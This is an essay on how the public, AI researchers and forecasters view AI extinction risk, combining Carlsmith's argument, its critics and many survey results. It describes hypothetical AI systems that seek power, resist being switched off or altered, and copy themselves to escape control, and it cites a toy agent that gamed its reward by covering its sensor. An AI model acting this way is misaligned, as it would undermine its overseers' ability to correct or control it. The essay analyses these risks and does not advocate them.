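# Why people outside AI research dismiss or set aside the risk of human extinction from AI

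## What is being dismissed, and by whom?

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that AI systems will cause human extinction, or will permanently and severely reduce humanity's power over its own future. Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener each raised some version of this worry early in the history of computing. In May 2023, many scientists and company heads signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, which says that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, which build some of the most capable AI systems.

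Most people have not signed such a statement and seldom think about the subject. Some have heard the argument and laugh at it, and others have an answer to it. Many would agree with the statement if a pollster read it to them, but would then return to everyday worries such as paying the rent. These attitudes have different causes, and to tell them apart we first need to know what the argument is.

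### The argument

Joseph Carlsmith wrote one of the most careful versions while working at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, uses six premises. In plainer words, and with his last two run together, they are:

1. People will learn to build AI systems that outdo the best humans at work that confers power (science, engineering, military and business strategy, persuasion) and that make and carry out plans.
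2. Companies and governments will have strong reasons to build such systems and put them to use.
3. Some of these systems will pursue goals that their makers did not intend, because building one that is safe in every situation is much harder than building one that merely looks good enough to release.
4. A system with such a goal will do better at it by gaining resources and by stopping people from switching it off or altering it, and some systems will act accordingly.
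5. This will happen on such a scale that humanity loses its power for good, or dies out.

People new to the subject tend to find the third and fourth steps odd. A "goal" here is just a result that the system's behaviour steadily pushes towards, and it requires no consciousness or malice. Unintended goals already appear in toy systems. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026), which goes on to reject the argument, describes an agent that researchers rewarded for keeping down the number of visibly unwatered tomatoes. The agent learned to put a bucket over its head and stop watering. The fourth step rests on what philosophers call instrumental convergence, the idea that whatever a system's goal is, the system is more likely to achieve it if it keeps running and has more resources. For example, a machine built to cure cancer can't do so after someone turns it off.

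Carlsmith estimates the probability of each premise, assuming the earlier ones hold, and multiplies the results. Someone can therefore think each of the six steps is more likely than not and still expect humanity to survive. If each step is 60% likely, the total is a little under 5%. Carlsmith's own estimate in 2021 was about a 5% chance of a catastrophe by 2070, which he called "disturbingly substantive", and in May 2022 he raised it to more than 10%.

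In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne ask how humanity might survive AI and find four main ways. The science may stall before AI systems become powerful enough to destroy us. Humanity may ban the research. Powerful systems may have goals that keep them from destroying us, or people may reliably detect and disable the ones that don't. Any one of these is enough. Someone who gives each an even chance of working if the ones before it fail should put the chance of disaster at one in sixteen. Cappelen and his co-authors like this framing because optimists then have to explain which of the four they are counting on. A sceptic may reply that whoever predicts the end of the world should carry the burden of proof, but the list is still useful because people who have thought about the argument for extinction and reject it can usually name one of the four as their reason.

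People could also cause human extinction by using AI to kill. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a drug-design system that researchers easily turned to generating thousands of potential chemical weapons. Most of the literature, and most of the ridicule, concerns scenarios in which the AI system itself escapes human control.

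Experts disagree about how much of this has come true. Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues (2026) wrote in February, in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, that current systems showed early signs of the relevant abilities, but not at levels that would enable a loss of control. They also reported that some experts consider such scenarios implausible, while others consider human extinction a plausible result. A more recent review, *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), scored the experiments on whether each test measures what it is supposed to measure, covers enough of it, and produces results that hold outside the laboratory. Its verdict was "weak plausibility", but it warned that this reflects the immaturity of the tests and does not show that the risk is low.

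Estimates of the risk need the same care, because people attach them to different events. Insiders call their estimate p(doom), or probability of doom. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), an explainer from the American news site Axios, points out that some people mean literal extinction by it, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control over society. Among philosophers, Swoboda and colleagues restrict existential risk to extinction. Cappelen and colleagues also count near-extinction and a loss of the ability to make meaningful choices, but not a world in which AI systems merely hold political control. Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety scientist whom Axios cites, puts his p(doom) at 99% or more. His estimate differs from Carlsmith's partly because they disagree about the facts, and perhaps partly because they are estimating different outcomes.

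In 2014 the risk was discussed mainly by a small number of specialists. That year the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, an influential book on how AI could threaten humanity. Two years later Eric Schmidt, then chairman of Google's parent company, dismissed the idea by asking whether humans wouldn't notice and turn the computers off. The release of ChatGPT in late 2022 brought the subject a much larger audience. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development, and in May Hinton announced that he was leaving Google, largely to criticise the company freely. The extinction statement followed on 30 May and made international news the same day, including DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023). Governments that met at Bletchley in England that autumn commissioned a series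 of scientific reports, and 29 nations, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated an adviser for Bengio and colleagues' 2026 edition. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers and describe a concern that has moved from science fiction into politics and the media while its plausibility remains highly contested. By September 2026 a mainstream outlet was explaining p(doom) to general readers.

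### Five states that look alike

The argument has made front pages, and people are in at least five different states of mind about it. Dividing them only into those who accept it and those who don't would hide these differences.

Some people have never heard the argument that AI could cause human extinction, though they may know chatbots well and have heard plenty about AI and jobs. They haven't dismissed the risk, because they have no view on it.

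Others have heard of the risk and set it aside without weighing the reasons for it, which is dismissal in the strict sense. A typical response is "that's science fiction". The forum post *Formalizing the "AI x-risk is unlikely because it is ridiculous" argument* describes this sort of gut reaction as the most popular objection in the wider world, though this is one writer's impression and isn't based on a survey.

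Considered disagreement is rejection after weighing the reasons. From a distance it can look exactly like dismissal, since both come out as "no".

Other people assume that engineers or regulators are handling the risk, much as airline passengers assume that someone checks the plane for metal fatigue. Sometimes they defer to someone they think knows better and adopt that person's belief about the risk, but often they adopt no belief about it and are only reassured that someone is dealing with it.

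Finally, a person can believe that the danger is real but rank it low among her concerns. Survey researchers call the importance people give an issue its salience. Belief and salience can change independently, and much of the confusion about public opinion on AI comes from measuring one and reporting it as the other.

A single respondent can look like several of these within ten minutes. Suppose a pollster phones a dentist in her forties. He begins with an open question, asking her to name the biggest problems facing the country. She says housing, hospital waiting times and crime. Judging by that answer alone, she seems never to have heard of extinction from AI.

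Next, the dentist answers a prompted question, which names the danger for her. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), a survey of the audience at an event at Harvard, used the wording of the 2023 statement and offered five answers from "Strongly disagree" to "Strongly agree". She picks "Agree", so she now counts as worried.

The Harvard survey also asked for the probability that AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". A respondent who answers 1% counts as a sceptic when compared with Carlsmith's figure, and if she then ranks AI ninth out of ten issues, she also counts as indifferent.

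These answers don't contradict each other. The open question shows what is on her mind this week. The prompted question shows whether she agrees with a statement when she hears it, and agreeing commits her to nothing. Her 1% could be a sincere estimate, in which case a 1% chance of killing eight billion people means 80 million expected deaths, enough to justify calling the risk a global priority. It may equally be her polite way of saying no. In the ranking, she weighs AI against concerns such as the hospital where her father is waiting for an operation.

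The pollster still doesn't know which of the five states the respondent is in. Two more questions would help. One is in the Harvard survey, which asked people how much they had heard or read about the argument before that day, on a scale from "Nothing at all" to "Expert level". The other is why she said 1%. If she says it sounds like a film, she is dismissing the risk. If she says the people who build these things must have thought of that, she is leaving it to them. But she might say she can't see why anyone would keep running a machine that had started to misbehave. That is a reason, and if she has weighed it against the replies, it is considered disagreement.

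### What considered disagreement looks like

The dentist's last answer is a rough form of one of the three arguments that Swoboda and colleagues tested. They had collected the arguments from newspapers, interviews and blogs and written them out as premises and conclusions.

They call hers the Checkpoints for Intervention Argument. Before any machine could destroy us, people would have to build it, hand it control of the resources it runs on, automate the economy, give it access to weapons and then fail to shut it down, and they could stop at each point. The psychologist Steven Pinker's version is that the way to deal with a doomsday computer is not to build one. They find the later checkpoints unconvincing, arguing that a system far cleverer than people would foresee being unplugged and copy itself elsewhere. They find the earliest checkpoint, not building the machine, more promising, but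 it requires people to recognise a dangerous system in advance and agree to hold back, and no leading laboratory joined the pause that the 2023 letter asked for. Their reply on the later checkpoints relies heavily on what a superintelligence could do by definition, which gives little reason for a change of mind to a reader who doubts that any real system will have such powers. Schmidt had changed his mind by 2023 and was calling AI an existential risk, though chiefly because of what people might do with it.

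According to the Argument from Human Frailty, AI endangers humanity only in combination with human carelessness, greed or malice, and because there are good reasons to guard against those anyway, scenarios of machines taking over need few resources of their own. The authors reply that some dangers might arise without anyone in particular behaving badly. If a defender of the argument counts those cases as frailty too, the premise becomes true of all technology and therefore uninformative. The authors accept that guarding against human weakness would reduce many serious risks, but judge that the argument's conclusion does not follow.

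According to the Distraction Argument, talk of extinction draws attention away from harms AI is doing now, such as biased decisions and misinformation, and suits the companies responsible for them. The paper concludes that the evidence for this is largely missing.

One of the paper's seven authors works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter, so a sceptic may want to check the reasoning. Of the three arguments, only the one about checkpoints concerns how likely extinction is. The Distraction Argument and the Argument from Human Frailty are about where to direct money and attention, so somebody could accept both in full and still put the chance of extinction at 10%.

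Thorstad disputes the likelihood directly by challenging the fourth premise. He grants that power would be useful for a wide range of goals, but this does not mean that most agents would pursue it, let alone to the point of permanently disempowering humanity, which the argument depends on. Money would help him with many of his own goals, but he says he would not rob a bank to get it even if he could get away with it, because he cares about other things as well. To show that AI systems may be similar, he asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, whether it would give every human tumours to speed up cancer research, and it refused with sensible reasons. Its answer to a hypothetical question shows that it can state the objection, but is weak evidence of how a far more capable system would act. His logical point holds without this example. He concludes only that the leading arguments, including the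 mathematical ones, fail to establish the step they depend on, not that there is no risk.

Dismissal can be hard to tell from considered rejection. *Why They Disagree* (2025) breaks down the case made by the investor Marc Andreessen, who holds that claims of AI doom are untestable, that extraordinary claims require extraordinary proof, and that the imagined machine is contradictory because it is clever enough to end the world yet so limited that a bug or blind rule-following could derail it. The third objection engages with the content of the argument, but someone could raise the first two against many predictions without having read any of them. Andreessen's premises alone don't show whether he weighed the case before rejecting it.

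### Who the outsiders are

"Experts", like "doom", is an ambiguous word here. AI safety researchers study the dangers of AI systems or try to reduce them. AI researchers are a much larger group who build or study the systems, and many of them have never worked on the dangers. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, found that those least familiar with AI safety were also the least concerned about catastrophe. Learning about the arguments may make people worry, or people who already worry may be more likely to learn about them. A survey taken at one moment cannot separate these explanations. Even famous researchers disagree. Swoboda and colleagues note that Hinton and Yann LeCun, both leading AI researchers, judge the risk so differently that one side must be fundamentally wrong.

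Experts in other fields are lay people on this subject, however distinguished. The climate scientist Alan Robock and the legal scholar Laurence Tribe signed the 2023 statement. Their signatures are evidence that some well-informed outsiders take the danger seriously, but they add little to the evidence that the danger is real. The list of signatories is also a limited measure of opinion because it doesn't show who declined to sign, although the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) mentions that Meta's leaders had not signed. The statement also gives no probability, so someone who puts the risk at 1% and someone who puts it at 50% could both sign it.

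Officials may have to act on the risk before they have made up their minds about it. The American congressman Ted Lieu signed the statement, but many legislators around the world have never had to take a view. Bengio and colleagues describe the policymaker's problem as preparing for a risk whose "likelihood, nature, and timing remains unusually ambiguous".

The general public is by far the largest group and the easiest to misread. The same Center for AI Safety press release cited a poll in which 61% of Americans said that AI threatens humanity's future, and the dentist would have said so too.

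## How worried are people outside AI research, compared with specialists?

Most Americans now tell pollsters that AI might destroy humanity. They are more worried than AI researchers on some measures and less worried on others, so the common view that specialists are worried and the public is indifferent is at best half right. The figures also vary greatly with the question. About 3% of AI researchers named existential risk when a survey asked what worried them most about AI, while 73% of Americans told another pollster they were concerned that AI could threaten human survival.

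### The public

In mid-September 2026 the news outlet Politico commissioned a poll from the London firm Public First. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17% of American adults said it was "almost certain" that advanced AI would destroy humanity, 20% called the risk significant and 26% called it moderate. In total, 63% saw at least a moderate risk, which news reports rounded up to two-thirds. Among people who had voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 the share was 70%, and among Donald Trump's voters it was 60%.

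Public First also polled Britain, Canada, France, Germany and Spain. Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати*, a Ukrainian article on the results, reports that 55% to 65% of people in each of the six countries see at least a moderate risk, and 22% to 33% see a very low risk or none. On average, 12% chose "almost certain", so Americans were more pessimistic than most. Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global*, a Romanian article, puts the share who see at least a moderate risk close to two-thirds in the US, France, Britain and Canada, which suggests a somewhat lower share in Germany and Spain. All six are rich Western countries, so these numbers don't measure world opinion.

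The 73% figure comes from Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September. In the poll, 38% of respondents were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, while 25% were not so concerned or not concerned at all. But when Quinnipiac asked which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose AI agents acting on their own. Many of the worried respondents may therefore not be thinking of Carlsmith's runaway system.

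Both polls followed weeks of alarming news, so a question asked over a longer period is a useful check. Since 2023, the pollster YouGov has asked Americans how concerned they are about "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth". In the first round, 46% were very or somewhat concerned, though at least four other possible causes of extinction worried more people. The answers from November 2023 look much the same, with 18% and 25% apparently choosing the two most worried options (YouGov, 2023). In 2025, YouGov reported that concern had risen since March of that year.

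By September 2026, liberals were more likely than conservatives to be concerned about AI ending humanity. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals who were concerned rose from 42% in 2023 to 61%, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%.

General unease about AI has changed differently from worry about extinction. Pew Research Center's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI* (2026) reports that 52% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life in June 2026, the same share as in 2023 and up from 37% in 2021. The overall share has not changed since 2023 because concern rose from 46% to 56% among Democrats and fell from 59% to 49% among Republicans. Conservatives' worry about extinction held steady over roughly the same period, so how people feel about AI in daily life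 is a poor guide to what they think about extinction.

In a YouGov survey from February and March 2026, 43% of people who had ever worked in the technology industry were concerned that a technology would end the human race, compared with 41% of Americans overall. That gap is within the margin of error, which was about three points for the full sample and larger for the subgroup. But 51% of the technology workers said they were not concerned, compared with 45% of all respondents, so about 6% of them had no opinion, compared with 14% of the whole sample. Experience in the industry seems to be linked more to having an opinion than to which opinion people hold. The comparison is limited because the question didn't mention AI, the overall figures include the technology workers, and people who held non-technical jobs in the industry count as technology workers.

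Pollsters get less consistent results when they ask how likely extinction is than when they ask how concerned people are. Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* reports a poll from May and June 2026 in which 27% of registered voters thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, though hardly any of them ranked AI among their top two issues. The SmarterArticles blog post *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) reports that 53% of adults told YouGov and Yahoo News in October 2025 that AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity. Fear is unlikely to have halved in eight months while other measures were rising. The two polls used different wording and different samples, and "destroy humanity" can include a ruined civilisation with survivors.

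All of these are prompted questions. Existential Risk Observatory's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* describes a survey with an open question. The group asks Americans to list three events "that you believe could potentially cause human extinction within the next 100 years", and counts people as aware if they list AI, robots or computers ("technology" is too vague to count). By this measure, 7% were aware in December 2022, just after the release of ChatGPT. This rose to 12% in April 2023, 15% in April 2024, 24% in December 2025 and 34% in August 2026.

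Each round had about 300 respondents from the online platform Prolific. With samples that small, chance could easily produce the move from 12% to 15%, but would rarely produce one from 24% to 34%. The Observatory puts little weight on the 34% figure because some respondents visibly don't take the questions seriously. It puts more weight on the direction of the change. In the latest round, two-thirds of respondents did not write down AI, even after spending a minute thinking about human extinction.

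### AI researchers

The most quoted numbers come from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, that has surveyed authors at the leading AI conferences since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the answers of 2,778 researchers in October 2023. The group asked different subsets of them several versions of a question about extinction. The simplest version, which the Harvard survey later adapted, was about extinction or similar disempowerment. The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. Individual answers ranged from 0% to 100%, according to *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026).

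The survey's mean is three times its median because some respondents gave much higher answers than the rest. In an invented example with the same median and mean, 5% and 16.2%, ten researchers answer 0, 1, 1, 5, 5, 5, 10, 25, 50 and 60%. Six of them put the risk at 5% or less, and three put it at 25% or more. A newspaper that reports only the median leaves out the most worried researchers, and one that reports only the mean gives a figure that hardly anyone in the group would recognise. Grace and colleagues give a less misleading summary by reporting that between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the version of the question, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction.

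AI Impacts asked researchers about the risk again in December 2024 but did not publish the results until September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian business news article, reports a median estimate of 10% and a mean of 18.3% for the simplest version of the question. Across three versions combined, 51% of researchers put the risk at 10% or higher, and 26% put it at 25% or higher.

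The doubling of the median probably reflects a modest change in estimates. People like round numbers, so the median tends to stay at 5% until enough people shift, then jumps to 10%. If two of the ten imaginary researchers move from 5% to 10%, the median doubles, while the mean rises by one percentage point. In the real survey, the mean rose by two points.

A team at University College London got a very different impression of the same profession when it asked researchers in more than 90 countries an open question, "What worries you most about AI?", apparently in 2025. Karanam sorted 3,718 answers by hand. *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that malicious use came first with 10.6%, followed by misuse, misinformation and jobs. Existential risk got 3.4%, keeping advanced AI under human control 4.0%, and human disempowerment 1.0%, so at most about 8% of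 the answers fell under these three headings, which are the closest to Carlsmith's argument.

Karanam takes this as a correction to the media's interest in extinction. In her title, she asks whether AI researchers are concerned about the existential threat and answers "Our survey suggests not". The survey question doesn't support so broad an answer, because a researcher who fears deepfakes most and still puts extinction at 10% would appear in her table under misinformation. The AI Impacts respondents fit that description. According to Portfolio, 83% of them saw the spread of false information as a substantial or extreme concern over the next thirty years, against 46% for powerful AI with badly chosen goals. Karanam's result is still evidence against the idea that AI researchers are preoccupied with extinction.

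Researchers also tend to be hopeful about AI overall. In 2025 Pew found that 56% of AI experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next twenty years, compared with 17% of American adults. These figures are broadly compatible with the AI Impacts survey, with which Portfolio contrasted them, because someone can think AI will probably do a great deal of good and also see a one-in-ten chance that it ends in disaster. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports on a small survey from October 2026, in which the trade publication Cybernews asked 103 AI researchers whether a self-improving system could pose a major risk to humanity within five years. About 30% found this very plausible and 33% somewhat plausible, while nearly half of the same group expected AI's long-run effect on humanity to be good.

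### Forecasters

Unlike researchers and the public, superforecasters have a lot of practice in putting numbers on rare events. Organisers select them for their unusually accurate records in forecasting tournaments. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute (2025) brought together 80 experts and 89 superforecasters for a tournament on risks to humanity's survival. The median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%, about an eighth as much. The rules defined extinction as a population below 5,000. For a lesser catastrophe, in which AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, the medians were 12% for AI experts and about 2% for superforecasters.

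These superforecasters were outsiders who had to work through the question to answer it, so their low estimates reflect considered disagreement rather than ignorance of the subject. They could still be wrong, since their record on questions resolved within months or a few years may not carry over to events at the end of the century.

The Institute now also runs a regular panel, and its June 2026 results reverse the usual stereotype about who worries more. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* asked for the probability that by the end of 2050 an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. The median superforecaster said 70%, the median expert 62% and the median member of the public 35%. So the lay public was much less worried than the specialists about an accident of ordinary size. (The experts on this panel include economists and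 policy specialists as well as AI researchers.)

The same experts put the chance of AI killing more than 10% of humanity by 2100 at 2% if progress to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. Much of the disagreement about catastrophe may therefore be about how quickly AI will improve rather than about what would follow.

The definition of "catastrophe" varies across this literature. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 AI risks had more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if nothing changes. Catastrophic meant, for example, a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, so a bad enough financial crash could count even if it killed nobody.

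| Survey | Respondents | Date | What the question asked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politico/Public First, from The Express Tribune | 2,064 US adults, online | 13–15 Sept 2026 | Risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity | 17% almost certain, 20% significant, 26% moderate |
| Politico/Public First, from Irtafax | Over 2,000 people in each of six countries | 13–15 Sept 2026 | The same | 55–65% at least moderate |
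| Quinnipiac University Poll | US adults | Published 30 Sept 2026 | Concern that future AI could potentially threaten human survival | 38% very, 35% somewhat |
| YouGov | 20,810 US adults | 2023 | Concern that AI will cause the end of the human race | 19% very, 27% somewhat |
| YouGov | US liberals and conservatives | Sept 2026 | Concern about AI causing the end of humanity | 61% of liberals, 44% of conservatives |
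| YouGov | 2,177 US adult citizens, online | 18 Feb–1 Mar 2026 | Concern that "a technology" will end the human race | 41% of all, 43% of those who have worked in technology |
| Yahoo News/YouGov, from SmarterArticles | 1,770 US adults | Oct 2025 | How likely AI is to destroy humanity | 53% somewhat or very likely |
| The Argument, from Jain | 3,008 US registered voters | 29 May–3 June 2026 | Whether humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% likely |
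| Existential Risk Observatory | About 300 US adults per round, online | Dec 2022–Aug 2026 | List three possible causes of human extinction within 100 years | AI on the list: 7%, rising to 34% |
| AI Impacts, from *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* | 1,321 of 2,778 AI researchers | Oct 2023 | Probability of extinction or similar disempowerment from AI | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
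| AI Impacts, from Portfolio | AI researchers (1,580 in the whole survey) | Dec 2024 | The same | Median 10%, mean 18.3% |
| University College London, from Karanam | 3,718 answers from AI researchers | Apparently 2025 | "What worries you most about AI?" | 3.4% existential risk |
| Cybernews, from Playtech | 103 AI researchers, online | 1–9 Oct 2026 | Plausibility of a major risk to humanity from self-improving AI within five years | 30.4% very, 33.3% somewhat |
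| Pew, from Portfolio | AI experts and US adults | 2025 | Effect of AI on the US over 20 years | Positive: 56% of experts, 17% of adults |
| Forecasting tournament of the Forecasting Research Institute | 80 experts from several fields, 89 superforecasters | 2022 | Probability that AI causes human extinction by 2100 | Median 3% for AI experts, 0.38% for superforecasters |
| Expert panel of the Forecasting Research Institute | Experts, superforecasters and members of the public | 19 May–10 June 2026 | Probability of an AI event with 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by 2050 | Median 62%, 70% and 35% |

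### Why the answers conflict

Survey results depend most on whether the question names the danger. In the late summer of 2026, 34% of Americans named AI when asked to list possible causes of extinction, and a few weeks later 73% said it concerned them when Quinnipiac brought it up. The gap is larger among researchers, where about 3% raised existential risk unprompted but half gave it at least a 10% chance when AI Impacts asked. Answers to open questions therefore can't be compared with answers to prompted ones. Even the two open questions differ, because the Observatory tells people that the subject is extinction and the London team did not, so the 34% and 3% figures don't show that the public is ten times as worried as researchers.

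The verb in the question also matters. Quinnipiac asked about AI that "could potentially threaten" human survival, while YouGov asked whether it will cause the end of the human race. A careful person might be concerned about the possible threat without expecting the end. YouGov's September figures were 61% for liberals and 44% for conservatives, so unless moderates were more worried than either group, its overall figure must have been well below the 73% that Quinnipiac found that month. Differences between the pollsters' samples may account for some of the gap, but Quinnipiac's softer wording probably explains much of it.

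Words like "concerned" and "moderate risk" don't translate into probabilities. The dentist who said 1% could tick "moderate" on Politico's scale without contradicting herself, and a researcher at 5% might tick "significant". In the Cybernews survey, which offered a choice of words instead of asking for a number, about 64% of AI researchers picked one of the two worried answers, almost exactly the share of Americans who saw at least a moderate risk. The sample was tiny and the question different, so this could be a coincidence. Still, much of the apparent gap between the public's 63% and the researchers' 10% arises because the first is a share of people and the second is a probability.

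Polls that ask the public for percentages measure very small probabilities poorly. Someone who thinks the chance of extinction is one in a million would have to write 0.0001%. Most people will put 0% or 1% instead, and 1% is ten thousand times too high. The same person can answer easily if asked for odds ("one in how many?"). The organisers of the 2022 tournament tried asking for odds in a side survey of the public. In a discussion under the forum post *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, a member of the team recalls that the size of the effect surprised them all. He expected experts and superforecasters to be less affected, since experts mostly already have a view and superforecasters are used to thinking in probabilities. If he is right, percentage questions inflate the public's apparent worry more than the specialists'.

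Comparing two surveys gives another reason to doubt that "likely" in a poll means what a forecaster means by it. In 2025, 53% of Americans said that AI was likely to destroy humanity. In 2026, the median member of the public gave only a 35% chance to an AI event killing 50 people or causing great damage by 2050. An AI disaster that destroyed humanity would also kill at least 50 people, so the smaller event can't be less probable than the larger one. The samples were different, and a few respondents may expect AI to destroy humanity after 2050, but this seems unlikely to explain the inconsistency. Many people who choose "somewhat likely" are probably expressing unease rather than estimating a probability.

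AI Impacts emailed 19,874 addresses in its latest round and heard back from about a tenth, so it can't exclude a substantial response bias in either direction. In the extreme and implausible case that every researcher who didn't reply puts the risk below 10%, the half of respondents who put it at 10% or more would make up only about 5% of the people on the mailing list. The survey also asked about the pace of AI progress, which gives researchers with no interest in extinction a reason to take part. Portfolio notes that the organisers think researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies publish less at the conferences the addresses came from.

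Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticised the 2023 survey after it generated widespread headlines about a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, replies in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that misunderstandings have led people to underestimate how sound the method is. Her team also checked whether some groups were more likely to respond to the 2023 survey. Such a check can compare researchers by things the organisers know about everyone on the list, such as where they work, but not directly by how worried they are, since only the people who reply reveal that.

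The Harvard event shows how far self-selection can skew estimates. Before the speakers began, the audience's median estimate for extinction or disempowerment was around 50%, ten times the median among AI researchers in 2023. The most striking statements from inside the companies also come from an unrepresentative group. SMARTmania's Czech article *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* describes video interviews that the non-profit Palisade Research recorded with twelve current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, puts the chance of extinction at about a half, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind says at least 10%. Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts and acknowledges that members of safety teams are overrepresented. The interviews are good evidence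 that some well-placed people hold these views, but they don't show how many do.

A less obvious problem with comparing the two surveys is that they were taken at different times. AI Impacts collected its latest answers from researchers in December 2024, and Politico polled the public 21 months later, after a summer full of news about AI systems escaping control.

### Which group is more worried?

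The fairest comparison on extinction itself dates back to autumn 2023, when both groups were surveyed within weeks of each other. Around 43% of American adults were at least somewhat concerned that AI would end the human race. Between 38% and 51% of AI researchers gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. The two questions measure different things, but the results don't show a large gap between experts and the public.

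The public is more pessimistic than specialists about the overall direction of AI, with 17% positive against 56% in Pew's surveys, and more in favor of slowing its development. In September 2026, 30% of Americans told Quinnipiac that companies should stop developing powerful AI until someone can evaluate its safety, and another 47% wanted them to slow down. In the Cybernews survey a few weeks later, just under 40% of AI researchers wanted slower development of the most advanced systems. In 2024, AI Impacts found that 34% of its respondents preferred a faster pace and 34% a slower one. But specialists are more worried than the public about accidents that fall far short of extinction.

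Specialists may differ more from one another than from people outside the field. AI researchers' estimates of the risk range from 0% to 100%, and the survey of experts in the previous section found that those closest to safety work tend to be the most alarmed. An outsider who puts the risk at 1% is closer to the median AI researcher's 2023 estimate than Geoffrey Irving is.

Only a minority of people in each of these countries are unconcerned. In the Quinnipiac poll, a quarter of Americans were unconcerned, and in Politico's six countries, between a fifth and a third of people saw a very low risk or none. Some superforecasters would have to give the same answer if they answered honestly, since 0.38% is a very low risk by most people's standards. Neither pollster asked unconcerned people for their reasons, so the figures give a rough upper limit on how many people dismiss the risk outright,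 but don't show how many of them had weighed the arguments first.

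## Why do people treat extinction risk from AI as somebody else's subject?

Someone can ignore the argument about extinction without thinking it false, because they see AI as somebody else's job. A dentist doesn't need an opinion on whether the bridge she drives over each morning is sound, because engineers inspect bridges. But no profession has the knowledge to assess the whole risk of extinction from AI, so people in each one can assume that people in another have done it.

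### When leaving it to specialists is right

In *Epistemic Dependence*, Hardwig (1985) lists things he believes without having the evidence, such as that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car keeps stalling because the carburettor needs rebuilding. He couldn't check them all in a lifetime, and he lacks the training to check some of them. He argues that such beliefs can still be rational. If a layperson has good reason to think that an expert has good reason to believe something, she has good reason to believe it too, even if she could never follow the expert's evidence. If she insisted on working everything out for herself, her beliefs would be cruder and less reliable.

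Experts depend on each other in the same way. Hardwig's example is a physics paper about a short-lived type of particle, with 99 authors. About 50 physicists spent perhaps 50 person-years collecting the data, and many of the authors would not have known how their colleagues arrived at a given number in it. We can hardly blame a physicist for having no view on AI when she has to take parts of her own paper on trust.

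Philosophers call this arrangement the division of cognitive labour, after Kitcher's paper *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990). Kitcher asked how a scientific community should divide its members among competing ideas. In an example quoted in a forum post, *Research Motivations and "The Division of Cognitive Labor"*, the evidence on the morning of 23 April 1787 favours the old theory of burning over Lavoisier's new chemistry by 51 to 49. At noon Lavoisier does an experiment that reverses the figures, and every rational chemist soon changes sides. If they had all worked only on the theory they believed, nobody would have been developing the new chemistry that morning. A community does better when some members work on ideas that most members think are probably wrong.

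The same reasoning applies to a danger that most people in a field consider unlikely. If economists thought there was a 5% chance of extinction from AI, most of them could reasonably carry on studying trade or taxes, as long as enough people were studying that risk. But nobody is in charge of making sure of that, so there can be gaps. *New Approaches to the Division of Cognitive Labor* points out that scientists divide up the work by responding to one another's results and to grants, prizes and prestige, and that this coordination "is neither planned nor explicit".

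### A question that no field owns

Hardwig accepts that deference can fail. The expert may have a stake in the answer or be giving in to pressure from colleagues. Experts may disagree, in which case he thinks the layperson should suspend belief or accept that she is choosing on a basis that isn't rational. Or she may be unable to find out who the experts are, which leaves her with nobody to defer to. AI raises the first two problems, which affect how an outsider chooses between disagreeing experts, but the third explains more of the inattention.

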